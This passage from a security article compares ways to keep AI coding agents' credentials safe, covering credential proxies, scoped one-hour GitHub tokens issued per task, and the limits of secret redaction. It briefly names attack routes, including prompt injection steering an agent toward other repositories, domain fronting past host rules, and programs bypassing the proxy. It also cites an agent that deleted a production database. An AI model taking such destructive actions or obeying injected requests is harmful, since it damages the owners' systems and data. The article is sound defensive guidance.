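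Docker's proxy can also supply a registry token, which avoids the cleanup problem in Codex cloud. For private npm packages on GitHub, the user stores a custom secret for `npm.pkg.github.com`, and the project's `.npmrc` names the variable that holds the placeholder. npm sends the placeholder in its request to the registry, and the proxy replaces it with the real token. A script that saves the variable's value to disk saves only the placeholder.

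Secrets already in the project folder remain readable. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that this includes `.env` files that git ignores, even in "clone mode", where the agent works on its own copy of the repository but can still read the original folder. A user who stores a production password in the keychain therefore also has to remove it from `.env`.

Docker forwards the user's SSH agent by default if one is available, although newer sandbox configurations have to request it. A narrow token in the proxy doesn't limit what the coding agent can do with a broader SSH key, so users who don't need SSH should turn forwarding off.

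### AWS references that resolve when a command runs

Some programs need the real value on the machine. For these programs, AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a method that stores secrets in AWS Secrets Manager. To query the shop's staging database, the agent writes a command with a reference to the stored password in place of the password. It then runs the command through a wrapper called `asm-exec`, which fetches the password and starts the database program with it.

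The agent's transcript and any saved approval rule then contain the reference, not the password. This would prevent many of the leaks that Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files.

While the command runs, the password is in the wrapper's memory and in the database program's arguments, which other programs on the same machine can often read. An error message can still bring the password into the context window.

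AWS adds a hook that runs before each tool call and blocks direct requests for stored secrets. But the wrapper must fetch the password using either AWS credentials or a local AWS program that supplies secrets, and other code in the workspace may be able to do the same without triggering the hook. AWS accurately calls the method "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". It works well against accidental copies but much less well against malicious code.

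### Misuse of requests that the proxy permits

An agent can still do harm with a token that a proxy keeps secret. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a proxy that could send it to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the production database. The proxy would have helped only if nobody had set it up to add that token to this agent's requests.

Limiting the token's scope is the best protection, since the service enforces it no matter how a request arrives. For the shop's agent, that means a GitHub token that can only read issues and code in one repository. If the service doesn't offer such a narrow token, the proxy can restrict methods and paths instead, for example by allowing only GET requests under the path for `example/shop`.

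These rules need care because the HTTP method doesn't always show what a request does. With GraphQL, reading data and deleting it usually both use POST requests to the same path, so the proxy would have to examine the request body to distinguish them. Anthropic's git proxy avoids this by rejecting GraphQL entirely.

A tool can be easier to restrict than general web access. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent connects to GitHub's MCP server and may use only two tools, one that searches issues and one that reads them. OpenAI's service holds the login, and the agent has no sandbox from which to send other requests. This setup suits an agent that sorts bug reports, but an agent that fixes bugs needs more access.

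Path rules and tool lists cannot be used to judge whether it is right to take an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a volume or publishing a package. It makes sense to require a person's approval for these actions or to leave them out of the agent's task.

### Secrets in responses and data sent to allowed sites

The proxy protects the credential it inserts, but a service can return other secrets. Some services exchange a long-lived secret for a session token. Anthropic warns that if a program in the workspace makes this exchange, the session token arrives there in readable form. It advises developers to make the exchange outside the sandbox and store the token in the vault.

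A service may also return the original credential, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For custom secrets, Docker checks responses and masks the value that the proxy inserted, including common encodings of it. It doesn't catch a secret split across several fields or inspect messages sent over WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open. This redaction has the same weakness as log masking, but here it is a second layer behind a proxy that has already kept the value out of the request the agent sees.

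Neither measure protects a database password that somebody wrote in a private issue. The agent receives the password when it reads the issue, and only a narrower scope would stop it from reading that issue.

Data can also leave through an allowed site, as stolen data did through GitHub in the Nx attack. The credential proxy can make this easier if it supplies a token that can create repositories or public comments, which a read-only token cannot do.

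Broad network rules leave more routes open. Docker's default list of allowed hosts includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides its AI models, and an attacker could have an account with one of them. Docker lets users remove such entries. OpenAI's sandboxes allow all outbound access by default, but developers can limit a sandbox to between one and 100 exact host names. Without that limit, code in the sandbox can still connect to any host, even if the developer has restricted where the credential can be sent.

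Domain fronting can also get around host-name rules. A program names an allowed site when it opens the connection but names a different one inside the encrypted request. This can work when one delivery network serves both sites. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists domain fronting among the attacks that its sandbox does not stop. A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and reject the request if they differ.

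### Programs that do not use the proxy

Many programs find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Curl, pip, npm and git follow them, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them by default, according to Anthropic. A request sent without the proxy skips its checks if the workspace has another route to the internet, and fails otherwise.

An operator should block direct connections before setting up the proxy, because a failed request is much safer than one that bypasses it. Node.js 24 and later can use proxy settings from environment variables if a developer turns the option on. For other programs, the operator can redirect traffic to the proxy at the network level, but the programs must still trust the proxy's certificate.

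Redirecting traffic through a proxy doesn't guarantee that the proxy adds credentials. Docker has a second proxy for programs that don't use the normal settings, which applies the same network rules but doesn't insert credentials. GitHub may then reject a developer's valid login because it received the placeholder. Putting the real token in the workspace would fix the error but undo the protection.

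Database connections usually don't use HTTPS, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's vaults can't supply the staging database's password this way. A function tool could run approved queries outside the workspace. AWS's wrapper allows more flexible queries, but the password exists briefly on the machine. A read-only database login would limit the harm if somebody copied the password.

### The proxy as a target

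A credential proxy holds secrets that would otherwise be spread across many workspaces, so an attacker who takes over the proxy may get all of them. If the proxy decrypts traffic, the attacker may also obtain the private key of its certificate authority and impersonate other sites to every workspace that trusts that authority.

The agent must therefore be unable to change the proxy or the programs the proxy relies on. With Docker, a command that supplies a token runs on the developer's computer, outside the virtual machine. If that command used a script in the project folder, the agent could edit the script, and Docker would run the agent's code with the developer's rights. Docker starts these commands in a new temporary directory and tells users to keep their scripts out of any folder the agent can change.

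The store behind the proxy also needs protection. On Linux computers without a keychain, Docker saves secrets in a file that other programs under the same account can read. This includes an agent that the developer starts directly on the computer, but not one in a sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic never return a stored secret through their vault interfaces, but someone who stole the application's key could presumably start a session with the vault attached and use the credentials without seeing them.

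Separate proxies or separate stores limit how much one break-in exposes. Docker makes most secrets available to all of a user's sandboxes by default, but the user can restrict each secret to one sandbox. A token that only the shop's agent needs should not be available to an agent that works on a stranger's code.

Anthropic recommends logging all requests at the proxy. GitHub may see only the user's token, but the proxy can record which session sent each request, making it much easier to find out what a hijacked agent did. The log belongs outside the workspace, where the agent can't alter it. It should leave out authorization headers and, in most cases, request bodies, or it will contain the secrets the proxy is meant to protect.

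## One coding task under two credential designs

A credential proxy keeps a GitHub token's value secret, but a hijacked agent may still be able to misuse all the access the token gives. A team can reduce this risk by issuing new credentials for each task.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in the shop's private repository, `example/shop`. It clones the repository, installs a private payment library, runs the tests against a database and opens a pull request. In Design A, the agent works with the developer's standing credentials, and a redaction tool masks any that appear in its output. In Design B, a small program outside the workspace, called the issuer, creates credentials for this task and revokes them when the task ends.

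| Part of the task | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the code and open a pull request | Personal access token for 40 repositories, valid for 90 days | GitHub token for `example/shop`, valid for an hour at most |
| Install the payment library | The developer's npm token, which can also publish packages | Download-only registry token |
| Run the tests | Login to the shared staging database | Login to a disposable test database |
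| End of the task | All three credentials still work | The issuer revokes the tokens and deletes the database |

### How the issuer works

The team first registers a GitHub App, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person, and installs it on the team's repositories. When the developer assigns the bug to the agent, the issuer signs a statement with the app's private key and exchanges it with GitHub for an installation token, which expires after one hour.

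The request can name up to 500 repositories and list the permissions the token should have. If the issuer leaves these out, the token covers every repository the app can access, with all the app's permissions. A team could easily overlook this mistake because the task works just as well with the broader token.

To open a pull request with the fix, the agent needs write access to the repository's contents and pull requests. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* has a personal token template for this kind of work. The template also includes permission to edit workflow files, which GitHub tells users to remove if they don't need it, and the bug fix doesn't. Write access to the contents can still let the agent push to the main branch, so the repository should have a branch rule against that.

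The setup script gives the registry token only to the install command, and the issuer revokes it before the agent starts. The registry determines how narrow the token's permissions can be. GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* lists a permission to download container images through GitLab's dependency proxy, and says that this type of token can't push them at all.

For the tests, the issuer starts an empty database, fills it with made-up orders and creates a login with a random password. Someone who steals this password gets nothing of value.

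When the task ends, the issuer revokes the GitHub token. GitHub requires the revocation request to include the token, so the issuer has to keep a copy. If the issuer crashes first, the token still expires within the hour. Test databases don't expire automatically, so a separate job should delete any more than a few hours old.

### GitHub's limits on scope and lifetime

| GitHub token | Repositories it can cover | Lifetime |
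|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | All those the user can access | No expiry required |
| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one owner | 1 to 366 days or no expiry, 30 days by default |
| App user access token | Those that both the user and the app can access | 8 hours by default, renewable |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The one that contains the workflow | Until the job ends, 6 hours at most on GitHub's own runners |
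| Installation token | Up to 500 by name, or all those the app can access | 1 hour |

The two personal tokens can last for months. An app user access token can too if the app's owner turns off its expiry, which GitHub advises against. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it wrote that classic tokens "are allowed to live forever". GitHub now removes classic tokens that go unused for a year, but this doesn't affect a token that an agent uses every week.

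Administrators can set a maximum lifetime of 1 to 366 days for personal access tokens, according to GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024). They can set separate limits for classic and fine-grained tokens, so a company can use a short limit to make classic tokens inconvenient without affecting the narrower fine-grained ones.

A 90-day token with broad access is realistic. CCBR's *Fine-Grained Personal Access Tokens*, a guide from a US cancer-research group, tells users to set the expiry to 90 days and select all repositories. Ninety days is the longest lifetime their organisation permits, and people have little reason to choose a shorter one that needs renewing more often. However, the guide recommends SSH keys or GitHub apps in most cases.

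Private packages can also lead a developer to use a broader token. If the payment library were in GitHub's own package registry, the developer would need a classic token to download it, because the registry doesn't yet support fine-grained tokens. They might add the package permission to a classic token that already has access to all their code.

### Repository-hours

One way to compare the two GitHub tokens is to multiply the number of repositories each covers by the number of hours it lasts.

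| Token | Calculation | Repository-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 40 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours | 86,400 |
| Narrower scope only | 1 repository × 90 days × 24 hours | 2,160 |
| Shorter lifetime only | 40 repositories × 1 hour | 40 |
| Design B | 1 repository × 1 hour | 1 |

In this example, the shorter lifetime accounts for most of the difference. But the narrower scope may help more against a thief fast enough to copy all 40 repositories in the first hour, because it would limit that thief to one repository.

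Repository-hours measure a thief's opportunity to use a token. Expected loss also depends on how likely a theft is, what the token allows and what the repositories contain, so Design A is not 86,400 times as dangerous. For example, an hour of write access to the payment code could be worse than a month of read access to old documentation. The figure also applies only if the thief gets the token on its first day. A thief who gets Design A's token after 60 days has 28,800 repository-hours left.

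The calculation leaves out the other two credentials. For the npm token, the permission to publish probably matters more than its lifetime. For the database login, the most important difference is that the test database contains no customer data.

### Why redaction comes second

In Design A, the credentials stay valid, so redaction must recognise them to keep them from leaking. GitHub began changing the format of its installation tokens in April 2026 and warned that software expecting exactly 40 characters may not handle the new ones correctly. A masking rule written for 40-character tokens could miss a new token or mask only part of it.

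New services cause a similar problem, because a scanner may not have a rule for their keys yet. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek appeared in public code in 2025. It also reports that keys from newer companies are much more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, which blocks commits containing secrets it recognises.

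Redaction must also cover every output. GitHub explains that its runner can mask only secrets used in the current job. If the agent opens a file from an earlier job and prints a password used only in that job, the password can appear in the log.

A developer's machine may also hold more copies of a secret than its owner expects. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, a later wave of the npm worm, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. These machines may not be typical, since 59% were CI runners and all had installed a malicious package. But each copy is another file the agent might open and print.

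The filter has to act before the text leaves the workspace. If it masks a password only when the harness saves the transcript, the model provider has already received the password.

Even a perfect filter could not stop a program from using a credential it already has. In Design A, the test program needs the staging password to log in. A malicious dependency running in the same process can use the open connection to copy customers' addresses without the password appearing in any output. In Design B, the same code finds made-up orders. The service that receives the credential enforces its scope and expiry, so these limits work even when nobody has noticed the theft.

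### Ten exposures with an 81% catch rate

Suppose credentials appear in the agent's output ten times during a week of work, and a filter catches 81% of exposed secrets. That rate is based on Apiiro's study of Claude Code settings, in which at least one of two scanners flagged 907 of 1,122 files, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

If the ten exposures are independent, the chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.81 to the tenth power, or about 12%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 88%.

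But if the agent prints the same password ten times and the filter's success depends only on the password's format, the filter catches either all ten copies or none, so the chance of a miss stays at 19%.

| | Independent exposures | Same secret, format decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one miss | 88% | 19% |
| Chance that all ten get through | About 1 in 16 million | 19% |
| Average number of misses | 1.9 | 1.9 |

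The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but in the second they all occur together. The second case is probably more realistic for a single password, since Cybernews quotes Apiiro as saying that scanners look for key formats. Ten different credentials, or one credential that appears in several encodings, would be closer to the first case.

If a secret's format determines whether the filter masks it, a team can find out beforehand which secrets the filter will miss by printing a dummy value in the same format as each real credential. The team can then start by replacing the credentials whose dummy values were not masked.

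The 81% only illustrates how misses add up. It comes from saved files, some with several secrets, not from live output. A filter that knows the exact stored values would probably do better on plain text, but either kind of filter could do worse on encoded or split values.

### What redaction does well

Many leaks start when a developer or an agent copies a secret into the wrong file by mistake. Redaction and scanning are most useful against these leaks. For example, a scanner that checks each push can stop the secret before it reaches the code host.

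GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public commits that listed Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It cautions against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and push. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, so each one had more room for a mistake.

By December 2025, the rate for Claude Code had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without it. GitGuardian notes that the fall followed the release of a new Claude model in September, but it doesn't separate the model's effect from changes in how people used it. GitGuardian's monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits is slightly below its full-year average of 3.2%, so it may have calculated the two differently. The overall rise and fall is more reliable than the exact ratio.

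Even the lower rate is a good reason to scan. At that rate, a team that makes 200 commits a week would leak two or three secrets a week.

Redaction also protects secrets that a team can't replace for every task. For example, a shop may encrypt its stored customer records with one key, and it would have to re-encrypt them all to change that key. The agent shouldn't have this key, but if somebody pasted it into an issue, Design B's short-lived tokens don't hide it.

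Detection can also lead to revocation. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically revokes one of its own tokens when somebody pushes it to a public repository. Anyone who finds a leaked personal token elsewhere can report it through an interface that requires no login, and GitHub revokes it. This works well because GitHub finds the token and controls whether it is valid. GitHub doesn't control whether the staging database's password is valid, so the shop has to change that password itself.

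Many owners don't do this. In 2022, GitGuardian confirmed that a set of leaked credentials worked. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million email alerts about newly leaked secrets in 2025, so a lack of warnings is probably not the main reason.

GitGuardian explains that replacing a credential is difficult because copies are often in build systems, container images and several repositories, and revoking it may break all of them. Design B largely avoids this problem because only one task uses each credential, so the issuer can revoke it without breaking anything else.

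GitGuardian sells secret scanning and software for managing machine credentials, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. Its 64% figure covers only credentials it could test, and the rate may differ for a company's internal passwords. Still, GitGuardian retested the same set twice and found little change, which is fairly strong evidence that many leaked credentials remain usable for years.

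### Theft within the hour

An hour is long enough for an automated attack. The TanStack attacker published 84 malicious package versions in about six minutes. A thief who gets Design B's GitHub token can copy `example/shop` almost immediately, and the copy remains after the token expires. A malicious commit can also do harm later if somebody merges it.

Under Design B, this thief still can't access the other 39 repositories or the staging database, or publish the payment library. The thief also can't reuse the token the next day.

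The issuer can reduce the risk further by providing the GitHub token only when the task needs it. It can supply a read-only token for the clone and revoke it before the agent installs any packages. An install script like the one in the Nx attack would then find no GitHub token. When the fix is ready, the issuer can create a second token for opening the pull request.

Malicious code still running in the workspace could wait for that second token. To prevent this, the team can copy the agent's changes to a fresh machine and push them from there, or keep the second token in a credential proxy.

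### Tasks that take longer than an hour

An agent may need several hours to fix a difficult bug, but an installation token lasts one hour. GitHub's library for apps can request a new token whenever the old one expires, but it needs the app's private key. The library must therefore run in the issuer, not in the workspace, where the agent could use the key to create tokens for every repository the app can access.

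As with cloud credentials, renewal extends access for as long as the issuer keeps supplying tokens. If the agent gets a new token every hour during an eight-hour task and the issuer stops when the task ends, the total is about 8 repository-hours, far below Design A's 86,400. But the agent needs GitHub only for the clone and the pull request, so the issuer can supply one token for each and none for the editing and testing in between, however long that takes.

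GitHub Actions has a firmer limit. A job on a company's own runner can last five days, but GitHub refreshes the job's token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, it tells users to choose a personal access token or another method. A personal token would bring back much of Design A's risk. A better option would be to save the agent's changes and open the pull request in a second job, which gets its own token.

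### Services that offer only static keys

Some services offer only a key that works until someone replaces it. GitHub's package registry has a milder version of this problem because it doesn't accept fine-grained personal tokens. If the task needs a long-lived key only during setup, the script can use it and remove it before the agent starts. If the agent needs the key throughout the task, it belongs in a proxy or behind a tool outside the workspace.

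A separate key for agents also helps, because the team can revoke it without interrupting the live website. Ideally, the key has its own spending limit or permissions. For tests, a fake version of the service may be enough. The shop's tests can use a fake payment service to check that the website sends the correct amount.

Redaction in Design B is also most useful for static keys, because a leaked static key works until somebody notices the leak, whereas a one-hour token soon expires.

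Open-source contributors have a similar difficulty, because they can't use GitHub's fine-grained tokens to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members. They can instead give the agent a token for their own fork and open the pull request in a browser. This takes an extra minute, and the agent never needs the broader classic token.

### The issuer as a target

Design B moves part of the risk from the workspace to the issuer, because someone who steals the issuer's private key can create tokens for all 40 repositories. A flaw that GitGuardian's researchers found in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, shows how much access one credential can give. The flaw exposed a token with too many permissions, which an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and obtain the keys of thousands of customers.

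The team can limit what someone could do with a stolen private key. GitHub never gives an installation token more permissions than the app has, or access to repositories where the app is not installed. An app for coding agents therefore shouldn't have permission to change repository settings. A team can also use separate apps for its payment code and its public website, and store their keys separately.

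The issuer is easier to protect than a workspace because it doesn't have to run packages, tests or model-written code. But it does have to decide which requests to accept. If it gave the agent a token for any repository the agent named, a prompt injection could make the agent request access to a different repository. The repository's name should come from the developer's assignment, and the agent should not be able to change it.

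### What Design B costs to run

Somebody has to register the app, write the issuer, choose the permissions and keep the system running. If the issuer fails, no agent can start a task that needs a login. If a token lacks a permission the task needs, the task fails, and a developer in a hurry may paste in a personal token to finish it. The team should therefore make missing permissions easy to request, or people will return to Design A without telling anyone.

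The extra work also depends on where the agent runs. If a team already runs agents in GitHub Actions, the `GITHUB_TOKEN` already provides this part of Design B, although the team still has to restrict the token's permissions. Most events caused by this token don't start other workflows, so the agent's pull request may not start the usual tests, and somebody then has to start them another way.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so when an agent opens one with the developer's token, someone else has to approve it. When an app opens the pull request, the developer who assigned the task may be able to approve it alone. A team that wants a second person to read the code then has to require that separately.

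A developer who works alone may not want to build an issuer. Fine-grained personal tokens can't fully replace one, because GitHub allows only 50 of them per user and their shortest lifetime is one day. But a one-day token for one repository is 24 repository-hours, far below 86,400. GitHub lets users save a link that fills in the expiry date and permissions, so the developer only has to choose the repository and create the token. They can delete it once the pull request is open.
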